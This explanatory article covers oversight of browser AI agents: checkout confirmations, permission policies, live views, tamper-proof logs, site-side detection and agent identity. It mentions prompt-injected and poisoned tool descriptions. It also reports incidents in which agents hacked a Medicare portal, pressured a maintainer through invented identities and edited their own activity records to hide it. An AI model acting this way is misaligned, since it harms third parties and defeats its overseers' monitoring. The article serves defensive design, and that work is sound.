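When Shopify introduced its tools in August, `proceed_to_checkout` only took the shopper to the checkout with a full cart. The shopper had to enter or check the details and place the order. This is a good place to stop, because everything before it is easy to undo and the checkout page shows the final total. Stopping there protects the shopper only if the agent doesn't then press the order button itself.

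The tool still works this way, but Shopify has since added tools to the checkout page, so an agent can now complete a purchase. By 29 November 2026, Shopify's *Web MCP tools* listed `update_checkout`, which can fill in contact details, delivery, discount codes and payment, and `complete_checkout`, which places the order "after the buyer confirms it". If the agent also collects that confirmation, the shopper's protection depends on what the agent accepts as a "yes". For example, it might wrongly treat "buy me the cheapest tent" as confirmation.

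Shopify's documentation is written for a shopper who is looking at the tab where the agent works. In a background tab, changes to the cart and the total would appear on a page that nobody sees. Shopify also tells agents not to bypass a tool by operating the page's controls directly, which is useful guidance but won't stop an agent that has been manipulated.

Some steps still need the buyer. Shopify's *Carts and checkout for agents* mentions signing in to Shop Pay (Shopify's payment service), a payment challenge and a review step. A payment challenge is a check that the card's bank may require, often through an app on the buyer's phone. It is the strongest of these safeguards when an agent runs unattended, because an agent that controls only the browser can't answer it. Some checkouts, including those for business customers and those with goods from another shop, have no tools, so the buyer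 has to complete them on the page.

For agents that don't run in the buyer's browser, Shopify recommends its backend MCP server. While a checkout is unfinished, the server's replies include a link to it for the buyer. An agent can fill the cart overnight and send the user the link. In the morning, the user can open it, check the order and total, and pay. No tool call has to stay open in the meantime. Of the designs available now, this one is best suited to purchases where the user is away while the agent works.

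### What current products stop for

Several products have rules about payments, messages and personal data. According to Search Engine Journal, ChatGPT asks before it interacts with a site and again before it makes a purchase, deletes data, changes account settings, sends a message or shares personal information. A separate safety review covers every call to a page-exposed tool. The rule on personal information comes closest to requiring permission to move data, but it may not cover other confidential information, such as a supplier's price list.

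In Google's design for Gemini in Chrome, as Parker described it in December 2025, the agent asks the user before opening certain sensitive sites (such as those for banking or medical information), signing in with a saved password, making a payment or sending a message. When Anthropic began testing its Chrome extension in August 2025, the agent had to ask before publishing something, buying something or sharing personal data, and Anthropic blocked it from financial sites.

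OpenAI's first ChatGPT agent, launched in 2025, had a Watch Mode that paused it when the user became inactive, VentureBeat reported at the time, and the agent refused financial transfers even if the user was present. Pausing is safe, but it removes the main benefit of a background agent, which is that the user can do something else. It is best kept for the few sites where a mistake would be serious.

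### How many questions do five tabs produce?

Suppose an agent compares a tent in five shops. In each shop it searches for the tent and requests a delivery date, for which it has to send the user's postcode. It then puts the cheapest tent in the cart and places the order. The number of questions depends on the agent's policy:

| Policy | Access to sites | Postcode | Searches, delivery dates and cart | Order | Total |
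|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about every site and every call | 5 | included in the calls | 11 | 1 | 17 |
| Ask about sites, personal data and purchases | 5 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 11 |
| Ask about the whole plan, then the order | 1 | included in the plan | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Ask about a plan with a spending limit | 1 | included in the plan | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The second policy resembles ChatGPT's, if a postcode counts as personal information. It is reasonable for one shop, where it produces three questions, but tiresome for five. The tabs run in parallel, so five requests for access arrive almost at once, followed by five nearly identical ones about the postcode. If each request appears on its shop's page, the user has to visit every tab to find them all. Repeating the comparison every evening for a week under the first policy would mean answering 119 questions.

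People who are often asked for permission may stop reading the requests. The clearest figures on how people respond to agents come from Claude Code, a coding tool rather than a browser agent. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission requests. The figure doesn't show how many requests they read, and most may well have deserved approval. In February, Anthropic had reported that new users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. This suggests that they had partly replaced approving actions with watching the agent, which is hard to do while working in another tab.

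Evidence on whether people read permission requests is older and comes from phones. *Android Permissions* (Felt et al., 2012) found that only 17% of participants paid attention to the permissions list when installing an app. Approving an agent's request is a different task, since the request may involve the user's money at that moment. Even so, it would be unwise to design a browser agent that relies on its user reading the sixteenth question as carefully as the first.

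### Permission in advance

The alternative is to ask once, before the agent starts, and have a program enforce the answer. For the tent, the user might approve these limits:

```json
{
  "task": "Buy one Ridge 2 tent",
  "sites": ["alpine.example", "basecamp.example", "cairn.example",
            "dune.example", "elk.example"],
  "maySend": ["name", "delivery address"],
  "maxTotalEUR": 190,
  "maxOrders": 1,
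  "expires": "2026-12-05T20:00:00Z"
}
```

The list covers data as well as sites, so it permits only a few named flows. The program has to check the list outside the model, because a planted instruction could make the model ignore a limit in its prompt. The program also needs one spending total shared by all the tabs. If each tab checked the €190 limit separately, five tabs could spend €950 without any of them exceeding it. The program should therefore reserve the money before it places an order, and release it only once it has confirmed that the order failed.

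The drawback of advance permission is that the user decides before knowing the details. They may accept a limit of €190 and then get a tent in the wrong colour, or one from a shop that charges for returns. If the agent asked just before placing the order, the user would see those details. A price limit also misses some obligations. For example, a subscription that costs €5 in the first month and €40 in each later month would pass a check on the first payment.

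Payment companies have started to enforce such limits outside the agent. Stripe's Shared Payment Tokens, introduced in September 2025, let an agent pay only a particular seller, up to a maximum amount and before an expiry time. In the same month, Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol, in which a user who will be absent signs the price limit, timing and other conditions of a purchase in advance. A limit enforced by the payment company doesn't depend on the model, but it protects only money, so the agent's own program still has to restrict what data each shop receives.

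For most shopping by a background agent, the third policy in the table is the best compromise. The user approves the shops and the data at the start, and the agent asks once more before paying, showing the actual product and total. Skipping that last question makes sense for cheap purchases that the user makes regularly and can return, such as a monthly order of coffee. This permission should still expire after a few months, because the user may forget giving it.

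## What can the user and the site see of a background run?

Google tells site developers that tools run visibly on the page, and that this leads users to trust that the agent has done the task as expected. WebMCP doesn't guarantee that tools run visibly, because the site's developer decides whether anything changes on the screen.

The ferry search in the first code example calls `showCrossings(crossings)` to redraw the list of crossings. Without that line, the agent would get the same answer, but the user would see nothing happen. A page can also show a result without showing what the agent sent. In the lamp example, the shop's page could show the price while the agent sent the message from the user's bank to the seller without it appearing anywhere.

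The user can still inspect whatever stays on the page in a background tab. The Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that looks after MCP, describes the shared page as a place where a person can review the agent's work. In its example, the browser fills in a search form and leaves the final click to the person. This also works in a background tab, because the filled-in form stays on the page until the user comes back. But if the agent goes through four pages while the user is doing something else, they will see only the last one.

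A headless page changes in the same way, but nobody sees the changes unless someone opens a live view or the agent's program saves screenshots. Some tools, such as a search of old orders, may change nothing on the page, even in the front tab. Google's promise holds best for work that leaves something lasting, such as a draft or a full cart, on a page the user will open later.

### Which tools does the page have?

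The W3C TAG warned in its October comment that users may not know which tools a page offers unless they ask the agent. Asking is a weak check, because an agent misled by a poisoned description may also mislead the user. At the group's September meeting, Matthew Atkinson said that the specification presents WebMCP as a way for people and agents to collaborate, but that it informs only the agent and "the user never sees any of it".

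Users can see the current page's tools in a panel in Chrome's DevTools, and try them out with a Google extension, the Model Context Tool Inspector. Both are meant for developers, and they show only the tools the page has registered at that moment. On the hotel site, the list would not include the filter tool until someone had searched for a city.

Nahas suggested in 2025 that users should see the full list of a site's tools when an agent connects, get a warning when new tools appear, and be able to switch off individual tools. The list and the switches would be useful, but the warnings would soon become tiresome because many sites change their tools as the user moves around. The hotel site, for example, would trigger one after a single search. A list that the user can open at any time would interrupt them less.

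### What the user can see and stop

Agent makers can give users several ways to follow a run. Most of them reveal a mistake without preventing it.

| Control | Effect on harm | In a headless run |
|---|---|---|
| Tab indicator | Reveals that an agent is active | There is no visible tab to mark |
| Live view | Reveals each step, and prevents harm only if the tool waits for the viewer | Works if the service offers one |
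| Stop or takeover button | Prevents later steps, but can't undo a finished call | Needs a live view or a separate control panel |
| Notification | Reveals the result, and prevents harm only if the agent waits for an answer | Works |
| Log | Reveals what happened afterwards | Works |

**Tab indicators.** Chrome displays a bar at the top of the window when a program such as Puppeteer starts it for automation, and a similar bar when an extension takes control through the debugging interface. Claude in Chrome puts the tabs it is using in their own tab group. These signs help a user with 20 tabs open see which ones to leave alone, but they don't show whether the agent is searching for prices or making a purchase. The indicator should be in the browser's own frame, because a dishonest site could imitate or hide one in the page.

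**Live view.** In the hotel demonstration on Cloudflare, someone watching the live view can prevent an unwanted booking because the tool waits for a button press. If the tool booked the room at once, the viewer would see the confirmation appear and could only try to cancel. The viewer also has to know that the session exists. With Cloudflare's command-line tool, the user lists the active sessions, copies the session's number and opens the view with a second command. Kitesurf sessions don't appear in that list.

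A live view of one tab is less useful when an agent works in five, because the user could be watching one shop while the agent makes a mistake in another. A list of tool calls from all the tabs, updated as they happen, would be easier to follow than five small live views.

**Stopping and taking over.** In Google's design for Gemini in Chrome, the user can pause the agent to take over, or stop the task. Stopping only prevents further actions, so if a shop has already received an order, the user has to cancel it with the shop. The stop button also has to end the whole task, because closing one tab ends only the calls in that tab while the agent carries on in the others.

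Taking over is harder to do well than stopping. The program should first wait for any running call to finish, or cancel it, so the user and the agent don't both change the cart. When the user hands control back, the agent has to read the page again, but it should not receive anything private the user typed in the meantime, such as a password. OpenAI built its 2025 ChatGPT agent so that the model couldn't see what the user entered during a takeover.

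ChatGPT's agent can send a notification to the user's phone when it finishes a task. After a wrong order, this may let the user catch the mistake while the shop still allows a cancellation. The notification needs to include the order details, such as "Ordered one Ridge 2 tent in green for €175", so that the user can spot a wrong colour. A message like "Task complete" would give them no reason to check.

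During an unattended run, the live view and the tab indicator are of no use until someone comes back, so the user depends on limits set before the run, notifications, and the log.

### What a log should record

Chrome's DevTools has a Tool Activity list with the status, input and output of each call. Cloudflare's users can open it in the live view. Gemini in Chrome has a work log where the agent describes each step as it happens. The DevTools list is more precise and the work log is easier to read, but neither is designed to show how data got from one site to another, which is the most important thing to know when several sites are open.

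Suppose the agent has booked a campsite pitch overnight. This entry, in an invented format, would let the user check the booking in the morning:

```json
{
  "time": "2026-12-05T02:14:09Z",
  "task": "Book a pitch for the weekend",
  "tab": 3,
  "origin": "https://camp.example",
  "tool": "book_pitch",
  "arguments": {
    "pitch": 14,
    "nights": 2,
    "phone": "+44 7700 900123"
  },
  "argumentSources": {
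    "pitch": "result of find_pitches at https://camp.example",
    "nights": "user's request",
    "phone": "message at https://mail.example"
  },
  "result": "Booked. Total 62 euros.",
  "approvedBy": "advance permission, 4 December"
}
```

The origin identifies the site, and the tab number distinguishes two pages from the same site. The entry needs the arguments because the tool name alone would not show what the agent bought. The result shows whether the site reported that the call succeeded. Without the sources, the user would see that the campsite had received a phone number but not that the agent had taken it from the user's mail.

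The sources are the hardest part to record, because a program that searches for copied text misses anything the model has reworded. If the search finds nothing, the program should record the source as unknown. Asking the model for the source would be less reliable, because it might give a plausible but wrong one. An unknown source is also a useful warning that the model may have made up the number.

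All tabs should share one log that lists calls in the order they were made. In the lamp example, neither site's record would look suspicious, and only someone who saw both records and the source of the message would recognise the theft. The log should include calls that failed or that the program refused, because they can reveal an attack that hasn't succeeded yet.

Such a log holds private data from every site the agent has used, so the program should leave out passwords and card numbers, encrypt the rest, and delete it after a set period. The program also has to keep the log where the agent can't change it.

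### Two cases of weakly watched agents

Two incidents in 2026 show how long an agent's actions can go unnoticed even when its operator keeps records. Neither is known to have involved page-exposed tools. Both happened while the operators were training or testing models, so they are better evidence about monitoring than about how ordinary browser agents behave.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had agents attempt a cybersecurity challenge 122 times. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agents had open internet access, and the developers' filters against cyber misuse were switched off. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. This happened in nine of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol.

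In the worst case, one agent submitted malicious code to an open-source project. It invented several identities and used them to pressure a maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

The activity began on 25 July. AISI's security team noticed it on 28 July, when general monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran, and it found the full set of 19 actions only by reviewing the transcripts afterward. It is now adding monitoring that can block an action as it happens.

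The agents' behaviour also shows why a log needs protection. When someone publicly challenged the malicious code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. An agent left messages on GitHub explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found the messages and used the accounts. A reviewer who read only one of the later runs might not have understood where the accounts came from.

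AISI warns against drawing strong conclusions from the numbers. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within the rules, and most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent. The 10 runs therefore don't provide a rate that can be applied to a shopping agent.

The second case involved an internal OpenAI model and a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The model's task was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, according to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026). It had trouble getting the information and broke into the site. OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

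The model needed no account. It found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting interface, and used this to read parts of internal program files and settings. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives the following dates, based on documents released in the Australian parliament on 23 November:

| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
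|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security team sees the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | 88 |

In June, OpenAI already had the records it needed to detect the breach, but it found the breach only when it reviewed billions of past runs after its agents attacked Hugging Face's systems in July. By October, the wider review covered about 50 petabytes of data and was costing more than $500,000 a day, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Most operators would spend much less by checking a few consequential actions on the day they happen than by searching everything months later.

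OpenAI's account of the damage also changed. In its email of 10 September, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or keys. By the end of the month, Anews reports, OpenAI listed credentials among the things the model had accessed. It still reported no evidence of access to individual patient records. Because an operator's summary may be incomplete, the owner of an affected site also needs the log entries.

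Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, accepted a parliamentary inquiry member's suggestion that Services Australia might never have noticed the breach on its own. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the government would also investigate why its systems had missed the intrusion. There had been signs, since the portal had refused some of the agent's requests before the agent found a way in, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

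After the email arrived, the agency's staff searched their own logs to check that the agent had done nothing beyond what OpenAI had described. The logs were useful once the staff knew what to look for. A site could look for such activity earlier by raising an alert when a visitor receives several refusals and then gets unusual data. This would be harder if the agent used a customer's login and made only valid requests.

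### What a site can detect

A site can infer from a call to a page-exposed tool that software has probably acted for the user. The rare exceptions include a developer testing the tool in DevTools and a script in the page calling it. But the site's server sees only the network request that the tool's function sends, not the call itself, and that request normally carries the same cookie and comes from the same browser as requests triggered by the user's own clicks.

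The site's developer can mark these requests. The ferry tool might contact its server like this, with a header name invented for the purpose:

```js
const reply = await fetch('/api/crossings', {
  method: 'POST',
  headers: {
    'Content-Type': 'application/json',
    'X-Entry-Point': 'page-tool'
  },
  body: JSON.stringify({ from, to, date })
});
```

The site can then separate tool calls from ordinary searches in its server log. The header is easy to add and worth adding for anything that involves money. It doesn't identify the agent or show whether the user was watching. If an agent presses the search button on the page, its request arrives without the header, so a missing header doesn't show that the visitor is human.

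A page can detect calls to tools made from HTML forms through events. The community group decided in March that the browser should send `toolactivated` and `toolcanceled` events to the page's model context object, according to minutes published by W3C. A site could use them to show a notice that an agent is filling in a form, which would also help a user who returns to the tab halfway through.

Sites have to rely on clues to detect agents that click. Automated browsers normally set `navigator.webdriver` to `true`, headless Chrome normally includes its name in the browser description it sends, and a cloud browser's requests come from a data centre. A program can change the first two, and requests from people who use a company network or a VPN can also appear to come from a data centre. Fast, regular input is another clue, but software that helps disabled people fill in forms can produce it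 too.

A site might also try to protect users by refusing purchases while the page is hidden. This would block a purchase if the user had switched to another tab while waiting for the agent, but allow it in headless Chrome, which normally reports the page as visible even when nobody is at the computer.

### One session, two actors

Many sites keep an audit trail, a record of who did what. In 2025, Nahas listed the shared session as a problem for these records because the site logs the agent's actions under the user's own access. If a company's accounting system shows that Maria approved an invoice at 02:14, an auditor can't tell whether she approved it herself or her agent did while she was asleep. A shop has the same difficulty when a customer denies placing an order.

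specification.website, a guide for web developers, points out that a page's tool runs as the logged-in user and that the server should apply the same authorisation checks to it as to any other action, such as a click. Those checks determine what Maria's account may do, but they don't show who used it.

Nahas proposed fixing this with OAuth delegation, a standard way of exchanging one access token for another. The new token can name both the user and the software acting for them, so the site could log an action as "Maria, through her accounting agent". The site could also give the agent fewer rights than Maria has, for example letting it prepare invoices but not approve them. But the site has to support a separate form of authorisation, which Nahas had hoped to avoid by running tools in the user's existing session.

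An order number could also link the user's log to the site's. If the site returned one with each result, the agent's program could store it next to the arguments and their sources. In a dispute, the user could then show which entry belonged to the order. The shop would have to decide how far to trust a log the customer supplied.

### Identifying agents

WebMCP's issue 116 concerns an allowlist, which would let a site offer certain tools only to certain agents. The site could name the permitted agents when it registers a tool. A bank, for example, might offer its balance tool to the browser's own agent but not to every extension. The community group put off this kind of filter in March, when it moved towards a shared list of tools.

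A filter would work only if the browser could identify the agent. The browser can identify its own agent and any extension that makes a call. When an outside program connects through the DevTools Protocol, the browser may be able to detect only that something has connected. An allowlist could therefore be fairly reliable in an ordinary browser but almost useless in a headless one controlled by a script of unknown origin.

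Signed requests let a site's server verify which company runs an agent. The company publishes a public key at a known web address. Its browser signs parts of each request with the matching private key and adds a header that points to the public key. The server fetches the public key and checks the signature. OpenAI has signed the requests of its cloud-based ChatGPT agent this way since 2025, and Cloudflare can check such signatures for its customers.

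A valid signature is good evidence of which company sent a request. It doesn't show that the user approved the action or that anyone was watching, and a hijacked agent's requests are still signed. Signing suits cloud browsers best, because the company can keep the private key on its own machines. In the user's own browser, someone could extract the key. The browser would also have to distinguish the agent's requests from the user's, when both may be using the same page.

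Identifying a visitor's agent reduces their privacy, because the site can combine this information with other details to recognise them again. If one visitor in 1,000 uses a certain agent, knowing this provides about 10 bits of identifying information, since 2¹⁰ is roughly 1,000. About 33 bits are enough to single out one person among 8 billion. A signing key unique to one user would be far worse, because it would identify that user on every site, even after they deleted their cookies. All users of a product should therefore share its keys.

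The label may also reveal something sensitive. A blind person might use an agent because a shop's controls are unlabeled, and the W3C's design principles advise against letting sites detect assistive technology. Shops could also use the label to charge some visitors more or to turn away agents made by a competitor. Anonymous credentials, which prove that a visitor meets some condition without identifying the visitor, would prevent tracking but not such discrimination.

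The user loses much less privacy once they have signed in, because the site already knows who they are. Sites could reasonably let agents read public pages without identifying themselves, and record the agent's name when it pays, sends a message or changes an account. The ferry company doesn't need to know who is looking up crossing times to Dover, but it has good reason to record that an agent bought the ticket, and the customer should be able to see that record in their order history.
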